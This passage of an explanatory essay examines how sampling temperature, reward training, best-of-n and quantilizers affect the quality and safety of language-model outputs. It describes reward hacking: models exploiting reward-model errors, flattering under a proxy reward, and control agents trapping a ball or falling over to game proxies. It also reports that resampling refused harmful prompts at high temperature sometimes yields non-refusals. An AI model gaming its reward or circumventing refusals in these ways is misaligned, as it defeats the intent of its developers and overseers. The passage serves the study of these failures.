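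The ordinary model tended to repeat itself. When it wrote short stories about a doctor, it often reused the same name and relationship to the patient. At a token temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more, but some broke down into non-words and fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning increased variety with less loss of quality. It gave a better trade-off than plain temperature scaling in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures, and beat every sampling method in six.

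The researchers also gave models up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. Standard DPO did best on the easy and medium problems. On the hardest GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning scored 10% higher than standard DPO at 128 attempts and 4% higher than DPO with a raised temperature. More variety made the model less likely to keep repeating one failed approach.

All of these experiments used temperatures of 1 or above, so they tested flattening. The algebra also applies to sharpening, but the experiments don't show that a lower temperature would strengthen the majority's preferences by the predicted amount.

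Strengthening a majority isn't always harmful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one dataset they used, and that much of the disagreement may have been random. If so, a lower temperature would remove noise, as it did with the chess players' independent mistakes.

### Single texts and averages

The formula for Q* also predicts a relation between reward and the original model's probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

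log Q*(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/λ − log Z

In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024), Tan, Valvoda and colleagues apply this to large batches of text. For N texts drawn from Q*, the average of log Q* settles near the negative of Q*'s entropy, which is a constant, so the average of log p plus the average of r/λ must also settle near a constant. The chance that a batch misses this constant by more than a given amount shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. If one typical batch has an average log p one unit higher than another's, its average reward should be about λ lower.

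This holds even if individual texts that are more probable tend to have higher rewards. Tan and colleagues point out that the two patterns together would be Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among individuals reverses when we compare group averages.

In large batches of texts from one sampler, average log p and average reward normally each settle near their own means, so the batches cluster around a single point. Despite the word "trade-off", the theorem doesn't establish where that point moves when the temperature changes. Tan and colleagues separately derive how some samplers affect a tuned model, but they assume a sampler that only removes tokens, so their derivation doesn't cover temperature.

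They tested the idea on an RLHF-tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using the reward model and original language model from its training. They generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 combinations of sampler and temperature, for 50,000 answers in all. The temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and each sampler also cut off unlikely tokens. To compare averages, they repeatedly resampled the answers from each combination into large batches.

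Among individual answers, log p and reward had a positive rank correlation of 0.38. Among batches, average log p and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. Batches sampled at a higher temperature had lower average log p and higher average reward.

That last result is the opposite of the flattery example with the stronger reward. There, lowering the temperature increased the average reward, whereas here it reduced it. To see what the ideal model predicts, we can apply Xiao and colleagues' covariance formula to the reward. The average reward changes with α at the rate

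covariance of r and log p + (variance of r)/λ

Both the covariance and the variance are measured under the sharpened distribution. The variance is never negative, so sharpening the ideal model reduces the average reward only if the covariance between reward and log p is negative enough to outweigh the variance term. Tan and colleagues found a positive correlation among individual answers.

But the correlation pools answers from all 25 samplers to 1,000 prompts, while the formula compares different answers to the same prompt. Prompts with obvious answers might produce texts that are both probable and highly rated, even if the more probable answers to each prompt scored worse. The real model may also be far from Q*, and its samplers worked one token at a time. Any of these could explain the result, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

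Slocum and colleagues found that output quality fell quickly at token temperatures above 1. This also seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' result, but the two groups used different models and prompts. The cut-offs in Tan and colleagues' samplers may also have kept out much of the nonsense that a high temperature otherwise produces.

Tan and colleagues repeated the test on a model trained with DPO and found a correlation of −0.97 between batch averages. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because their way of calculating the reward builds in some negative correlation. DPO has no separate reward model, so they calculated the reward from the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the original model's. If the tuned probability stays the same, a higher original probability lowers that ratio.

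### How far real models depart from the formula

Reward training only approximates Q*. Faria and Smith explain that sampling exactly from Q* is intractable because Z is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead train one network to do well on average across many prompts, which makes the approximation worse for some prompts. *Agentic Monte Carlo*'s proof identifies the best possible distribution, but we can't use it to measure how close a particular training run came to that distribution.

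Developers may also stop training well before the model reaches Q*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from p. It cites evidence that the penalty yields more proxy reward at the same distance, but no more true reward. The λ in a developer's code may therefore poorly predict how strongly the finished model favours high rewards.

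Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. They add that a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Lowering the sampling temperature would then favour those exploits wherever training had already made them the most probable outputs.

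Even if training reached Q* exactly, temperature would act on each token and not on whole answers. The ideal tuned model's probability for a next token v is

Q*(v) ∝ p(v) × average of exp(r/λ) over the continuations of v

where the average weights each continuation by its probability under p. A pure imitator's next-token probabilities have no such term. Suppose two openings are equally likely under p, but this average is twice as high for one of them. The ideal tuned model chooses that opening twice as often, and at T = 0.5 it chooses it four times as often. Token-by-token sharpening of a tuned model can therefore select for rewards that depend on the rest of the answer.

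But the number of wordings still matters. In the first tuned model, suppose every plain answer starts with the same token, while flattering answers start with one of ten equally common tokens. The plain opening then has a probability of 0.31, and each flattering one about 0.07. Sampling at T = 0.5 cuts flattery from 69% to 33%, and greedy decoding eliminates it. Real training might instead make one flattering phrase very common, and lowering the temperature would then increase flattery.

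Sharpening a reward-trained model can also reduce its accuracy, as it did for DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL on MATH500. The formula shows two influences on a tuned model's probabilities, but we still have to test the model to find out what a particular temperature will do.

### Who can still lower the temperature?

Users can no longer set the temperature on some of the main commercial models. OpenAI generally doesn't let users change the sampling settings on its reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. A thread on the company's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes GPT-5's error message that the temperature parameter is not supported. In another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a user's table lists an exception for GPT-5.2, which accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

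Anthropic has also removed the temperature setting from some models. Amazon's general reference for using Claude on AWS, *Request and Response*, lists a temperature between 0 and 1, with a default of 1. But Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens), according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies, ignores these settings if a user sends them.

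A personal blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), reports that any non-default temperature causes an error on Anthropic's own interface, and recommends using the prompt to guide the output's style instead. It also reports Anthropic's warning that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, so even on older models that setting wasn't quite the theory's deterministic greedy decoder.

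These restrictions apply to users. A developer can still choose a temperature internally, or train a model to produce sharpened outputs at T = 1. Someone who sees only the answers can't easily tell how much they have been sharpened.

The analysis of pure imitators probably describes few widely used chat assistants, because large developers generally train them on human preferences. It still applies fairly directly to base models, to translation systems trained only on human translations, and to chess imitators such as Maia. For models trained on a reward, the same temperature formulas apply to the tuned distribution, whose most probable answer may be one that people rarely gave.

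## What happens when each kind of selection is pushed hard?

A sharpened imitator's moderate behaviour could have any of three explanations. First, no step of its procedure compares the results of actions, so it doesn't select extreme plans for their impressive results. Second, it stays fairly close to the base distribution p. Third, p may consist mostly of decent behaviour, in which case almost any way of sampling from it will look decent too.

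These explanations predict much the same behaviour when selection is mild, but their predictions differ more as it gets stronger. If comparing results causes the trouble, increasingly strong selection on a proxy reward should do damage that the same pressure on log p does not. If distance from p causes it, both kinds of selection should go wrong at about the same distance. If the decency of p matters most, the same sampler should do well or badly depending on the people or the training behind p.

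### Best-of-n with a faulty score

Raising n in best-of-n is a convenient way to select harder because the score and the model stay the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took early measurements of the effect of harder selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality and trained proxy reward models on its preference labels. As n grew, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising.

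*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline as a winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. Similarly, the highest-scoring output in best-of-n tends to be one whose score is too high, and every extra draw is another chance to find such an output.

How soon this happens depends on where the proxy goes wrong. Rank all outputs by proxy score and let u be an output's percentile, from 0 to 1. An ordinary draw from p is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. Best-of-n has a density of n × u^(n−1), which crowds towards 1 as n grows. If t(u) is the true quality of outputs at percentile u, the average true quality is

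∫ t(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

Suppose the proxy is accurate below the 95th percentile, so that true quality equals u there, but every output above that point is worthless. The average then comes to n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1). A q-quantilizer on the same proxy draws evenly from the top fraction q instead:

| n, or 1/q | Best-of-n, proxy score | Best-of-n, true quality | Quantilizer, proxy score | Quantilizer, true quality |
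|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.451 | 0.500 | 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.619 | 0.875 | 0.680 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.517 | 0.950 | 0.463 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.324 | 0.975 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.006 | 0.995 | 0 |

The quantilizer does better than best-of-n at the mild setting and worse at the strict ones, where q is 0.05 or lower and its whole slice lies in the faulty region. Its guarantee still holds, but at q = 0.05 the guaranteed average is zero. A designer who doesn't know how much of the top is faulty can't tell from the proxy score that quality has collapsed.

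Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and several related methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as selection strengthens. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A decline is therefore common but not universal. Someone who can measure true quality on a sample of outputs can find the best n by looking for the turning point.

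They first tested this with a fault they designed. They generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt with Pythia, a small open language model, and scored them with a proxy reward model. They set true quality equal to the proxy score, except in a chosen top percentage of responses, where true quality fell as the proxy score rose. As n grew, true quality under best-of-n rose and then dropped. A softer method also draws n responses but picks one at random, favouring high scorers to a degree that the researchers tuned against true quality. Even when the fault covered only the top 5% of responses, this method did about 10% better than best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

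In a second experiment, the researchers planted no fault and instead trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger reward model, sometimes after flipping a quarter of the labels. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward peaked and then declined as before. Where a proxy's scores disagreed with the larger model's throughout, no selection worked best. The "true" reward here was also a model of people's preferences, so the experiment measures disagreement between two reward models, and the larger one could itself have given high scores to bad outputs.

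### Why the damage grows with n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned from log p, the score in their work on sharpening, to imperfect reward models. Their analysis connects the winner's curse to the density ratio. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on outputs drawn from p, or more exactly the square root of its mean squared error. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as probable, so the mean squared error of the output it returns is at most nε². Its average error is then at most

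√n × ε

This is the k/q argument again, with squared error in place of harm. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.2 for four draws and 1.0 for a hundred, which covers the whole scale. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss grows at about this rate. But with too few draws, the sampler misses good outputs that are rare under p. The best n lies in between and depends on ε, which a developer seldom knows for a particular prompt.

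They show the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an open reward model called OASST to choose among answers from several language models. As n grew, accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising.

Their remedy resembles a quantilizer. It maximizes average reward minus a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from p, a measure of distance that grows with the square of the density ratio. With γ for the price of that distance, the solution is

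Q(y) = p(y) × max{0, (r(y) − c)/γ}

where the cut-off c takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 under p, and γ is 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8. The rule discards the bottom 80% of the probability and raises the very best output to 10 times its original probability, the same maximum as for a 0.1-quantilizer. The difference is that outputs just above the cut-off get very little weight, and the weight rises steadily with the score. For a fixed γ, Huang and colleagues prove a minimum level of performance that further draws can't erode, and accuracy on GSM8K did not collapse as n grew.

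A KL penalty has no such cap. Huang and colleagues point out that the usual solution, p × exp(r/λ), can raise an output's probability by an exponentially large factor, and that for some problems no choice of λ matches their method's guarantee.

These results support limiting departure from p, provided the limit is on the density ratio. They give less support to the idea that KL divergence measures the danger. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, note that the KL divergence of best-of-n from p is at most log n. Even with all 12,600 responses in Khalaf and colleagues' experiment, that limit is only about 9.4 nats. Greedy decoding was about 21 nats from p in the earlier 200-token example, with no proxy to exploit. A smaller divergence can therefore do more damage when a faulty score determines which responses are favoured, as one would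 expect if ranking outcomes is the main source of trouble.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also give some reason to expect the same of reward training. They prove that best-of-n and KL-limited reward maximization become alike, per token, as texts get longer. Their proof requires n to grow exponentially with length and the reward to add up over neighbouring tokens. A reward model that judges a whole answer doesn't meet the second condition.

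### Carey's three control tasks

Best-of-n experiments on text don't include human demonstrations, but Carey's three control tasks do. The table shows how the maximizer exploited the proxy in each task.

| | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did | Human runs in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | About 9 of 901 |
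| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Hop forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over | About 38 of 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | About 4 of 380 |

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on every task, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers with a larger q did not improve much on imitation there. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which overstates its advantage over imitation.

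In Hopper, human runs with more forward lean also tended to go better, so the top slice contained better hopping. Lean stopped being a useful proxy only when a maximizer took it further than any person had. A quantilizer works best with a proxy like this, because it can use the correlation in the human data and stop before the correlation no longer holds.

The Pinball result went against the theory. Pinball was the only one of the three with an upper limit on hidden gains, which Carey's guarantee requires, yet quantilizing did not help there. Even the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, so the networks had apparently not learned to play like the filtered runs. An imitator trained on four good games may play worse than one trained on 380 ordinary ones. If so, the result is due more to the difficulty of building a quantilizer from few demonstrations than to a fault in the selection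 rule.

The experiment supports moderating selection by staying near human behaviour rather than by avoiding ranking altogether. The quantilizers ranked human runs by a faulty proxy and still avoided the worst of the maximizers' behaviour. But the maximizers learned from reward alone and did not start from p, so the two groups differed in both selection pressure and use of human data.

Carey also didn't vary the temperature. In Hopper, the networks predicted a movement for each joint, and the simulated robot carried out the average of the predicted movements. This is neither ordinary sampling nor greedy decoding, so even the "plain imitator" in that task did not sample from p.

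### Separate weights for likelihood and reward

Lowering the temperature of a reward-trained model strengthens the original probabilities and the reward together. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give each its own weight. They maximize the average of

β × r(y) + (α − 1) × log p(y)

minus the KL divergence from p. Solving this in the same way as before gives

Q(y) ∝ p(y)^α × exp(βr(y))

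With α = 1, the formula gives the ideal result of reward training, and β equals 1/λ. With β = 0, it gives the power distribution, which is ordinary temperature sampling if the output is a single token. Setting α to 0 removes p from the formula, and a very large β then picks whatever scores highest on the proxy.

The four investment plans show how much difference the separate weights make. The proxy is money, as before.

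| | α | β | Probability of the market crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Reward-trained model | 1 | 0.1 | 95% |
| The same model at T = 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 99.9% |
| Extra weight on likelihood only | 2 | 0.1 | 4% |
| No weight on likelihood | 0 | 0.1 | 99.98% |

Doubling α alone cuts the chance of the crash from 95% to 4%, because the crash is rare under p. The added weight on likelihood limits the proxy's influence, as people hoped the KL penalty would. The same change would make a harmful plan more likely if most investors already chose it.

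Wang and colleagues tested the formula on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures. Their main model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that reads both images and text. The model answered with one letter from at most five options, so the researchers could calculate the formula exactly without drawing many samples. They paired the model with an artificial proxy that pointed to a wrong answer at a rate they set. They tuned α and β on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041.

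Ordinary sampling scored 63.4%. Greedy decoding scored only slightly higher, at 66.1%, but the proxy's errors could not affect it. Following the proxy alone matched the proxy's accuracy, scoring about 90% when the proxy was right 90% of the time and about 10% when it was right 10% of the time. The tuned combination generally beat both the model and the proxy.

As the proxy got worse, the best weights changed in a way that has a simple explanation. Suppose the model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that answers it considers 70% likely are right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the proxy is right with probability a, independently of the model, and otherwise points to one of the m − 1 wrong options at random. Bayes' rule then says to multiply p by exp(β) for the option the proxy picked, where

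β = ln[a(m − 1)/(1 − a)]

With four options, β is 3.3 when the proxy is right 90% of the time, 1.1 when it is right half the time, and 0 when it is right 25% of the time, which is the same as guessing. At 10%, β is −1.1, because a proxy that does worse than guessing still gives information about what to avoid. Always giving the most likely answer amounts to multiplying α and β by the same large number, so only their ratio affects which answer is chosen.

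The measured weights roughly followed this pattern. With a very accurate proxy, the best α was close to 0, because the proxy was sufficient on its own. With a moderately accurate proxy, α was larger and the combination relied more on the model's confidence. When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the rate of random guessing on this test, the best β was negative and the combination's accuracy rose again. When β could not be negative, the combination performed only as well as the model without the proxy. Tests with two other models gave similar results.

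The setting is forgiving because a question with five options has no rare, elaborate exploits that a proxy could score highly. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a wrong proxy, but not how searching for such exploits makes that effect worse. The artificial errors were also unrelated to the mistakes that a reward model would make after learning from people.

The advantage of greedy decoding also depends on the model favouring right answers, not on likelihood itself. Wang and colleagues describe a case with two questions, each with two possible answers. The best α is as large as possible if the model favours the right answer to both questions, and as negative as possible if it favours the wrong answer to both. Greedy decoding beat sampling on ScienceQA because LLaVA usually favoured the right answer, which supports the explanation that p was decent.

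Their second experiment supports the same point with whole answers to GSM8K problems. One of four language models generated up to 200 answers to each problem, and each answer's score was a weighted sum of the four models' log-probabilities for it, averaged per token. The researchers tuned the weights on 200 problems. When the generator was Gemma-3-1B, which got 43.7% of the problems right by itself, the tuned weight on its own likelihood was about zero, and the weight on the likelihood of Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four at 81.5%, was 34. When the generator was Qwen2-1.5B, which got 44.1% right, the weight on its own likelihood was negative. Only the two stronger generators had a substantial positive weight on their own likelihood, and no method helped much when Phi-3.5-mini was the generator.

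A second model's log p is closer to a utility in Taylor's sense than the generator's own, because the designer can replace or reweight it without changing the distribution that produces the answers.

### Temperature and refusals

Language models that developers have trained to decline harmful requests give a more direct test of whether sharpening makes behaviour safer. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four such models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or complied. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the verdict changed between seeds at a fixed temperature:

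| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Lower temperatures made the models more consistent but didn't make them refuse more often. Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen warns that some high-temperature replies may have been too incoherent to count as compliance, so this result doesn't show that a high temperature is safer.

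The combination makes sense if sharpening strengthens whichever response is already more probable. If a model grants nine requests 5% of the time each and a tenth 60% of the time, its average compliance rate is 10.5%. Greedy decoding always refuses the nine and always grants the tenth, so the average barely changes, to 10%, but all of the compliance now falls on one request.

In Larsen's data, models were less consistent on the kinds of requests they granted more often. They often complied with requests for copyrighted text, but their verdicts on those requests changed often, while their verdicts on self-harm requests were the most consistent. Larsen suggests that training gives clearer guidance on self-harm than on copyright. When the guidance is clear, p is nearly all refusals, so temperature matters little. Lowering the temperature when the guidance is unclear makes the verdicts more consistent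 but no better.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* seems at first to contradict this, since it finds that models refuse less often at a higher temperature. It takes prompts that seven models refused under greedy decoding and samples new replies at T = 2. On average, 91.9% of these were still refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and test sets. With ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

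But this measure can only go down, because it starts with prompts the model refused greedily and leaves out those it answered greedily but would have refused on another draw. Larsen's average includes changes in both directions. The temperatures also differ. Larsen stopped at T = 1, where the sampler uses the model's own probabilities, while T = 2 makes them much flatter.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* proposes a method that sharpens only the choice of whether to refuse. It starts a greedy reply and checks whether the opening matches a known refusal. If it does, the method returns the greedy refusal. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples at the high temperature. This kept 98.3% of greedy refusals and left nearly all other replies as varied as before. The method also keeps mistaken refusals, and a model should have answered about half of the test prompts.

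All of these models had learned to refuse through training after imitation, so the results concern a p that developers had already improved. The results fit the third explanation best. Sharpening helped where that training, not the sampler, had made refusal the most probable reply. Both studies judged single replies to requests, and refusal rates don't measure the harm that an agent acting through software could do without anyone asking for it.

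### A thousand copies of one decision

A limit on the average harm of a single decision may be of little use for judging many decisions taken together. Suppose a thousand copies of an imitator each choose among the four investment plans.

| | Average number buying the index fund | Chance that at least one copy crashes the market |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution p | 600 | 63% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 783 | 0.2% |
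| Greedy | 1,000 | 0% |
| 0.1-quantilizer on money | 0 | Over 99.9% |

If one bad act is enough for disaster, variety is dangerous, and greedy decoding is by far the safest of the four. The quantilizer's tenfold increase in crash risk looked tolerable for one copy, which would crash one time in a hundred, but with a thousand copies at least one crash is almost certain.

Greedy decoding has the opposite weakness. Suppose ten methods for a job are about equally common, with one slightly ahead, and one of the ten has an unnoticed flaw. With ordinary sampling, about 100 of the thousand copies use the flawed method, whereas with greedy decoding there is a 10% chance that all thousand use it and a 90% chance that none do. Each copy is equally likely to fail in both cases, so the average number of failures is about 100 either way. But if customers can cope with 300 failures and not with a complete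 outage, the greedy copies are far more dangerous.

The earlier limits don't cover this because the density ratio multiplies across copies. For one choice of the index fund, greedy decoding has a ratio of 1.67. For a thousand copies that would otherwise choose independently, the ratio for "all buy the index fund" is 1.67 to the thousandth power, or about 10²²². As with long texts, that number matters only if the harm depends on the exact combination. If the harm from each copy simply adds up, the limit of 1.67 still applies to the total. The harm from a bank run or a shortage doesn't add up this way, because the damage from each copy depends on how many others do the same.

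Uniform copies are also poor checks on each other. A majority vote can correct scattered errors, but a thousand greedy answers to the same prompt carry no more information than one. Uniformity does make a flaw easier to find, because one test shows what every copy will do, but someone has to think of running that test.

Real copies would vary somewhat. They would receive different prompts, and Larsen found that 5% to 12% of verdicts changed between seeds even at T = 0. Small differences in the order of a processor's arithmetic can change a close choice between tokens, and part of the variation came from the judge. People vary much more than this, which often keeps them from all making the same mistake at once. Sharpening an imitator of those people removes some of that protection, even when each action it takes is a common one.

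### Telling the explanations apart

Best-of-n allows a cleaner test, because its distance from p depends almost entirely on n rather than on the score. With 50 draws, the KL divergence is about 2.9 nats and no output becomes more than 50 times as probable, whether the score is a reward model's rating, log p or an arbitrary number attached to each text. This assumes that ties are rare and that each text is improbable. The arbitrary number is a useful control because it moves the sampler just as far from p as the reward model does but has no connection with harm. Averaged over many random numberings, the expected harm is therefore the same as under p.

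Distance from p therefore limits how bad the result can be, while the score determines how much of that possible damage occurs. A proxy reward tends to cause much of it, because selecting for high scores also selects for the proxy's errors. Selecting for log p causes errors too, such as the short and repetitive texts described earlier, and accuracy on some mathematics tests fell when researchers took more draws and kept the most probable. So the absence of a proxy doesn't protect quality, but it does remove the tendency to favour actions for their impressive results, which blank or looping text seldom has.

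A full test would compare all three scores at the same n, using one pure imitator and one set of tasks. It would then repeat the comparison with an imitator of more careless people, to see how much of the good behaviour came from p. Khalaf and colleagues kept the model fixed but selected only on rewards. Wang and colleagues varied both weights, but mainly on questions with a few options. The chess imitators come closest to testing the effect of changing p. Greedy play removed the players' scattered errors and kept the blunders that most of them shared, but bad chess moves do no harm outside the game. Neither the refusal studies nor Carey's control tasks show what a pure imitator does over a long series of real actions as the temperature falls.
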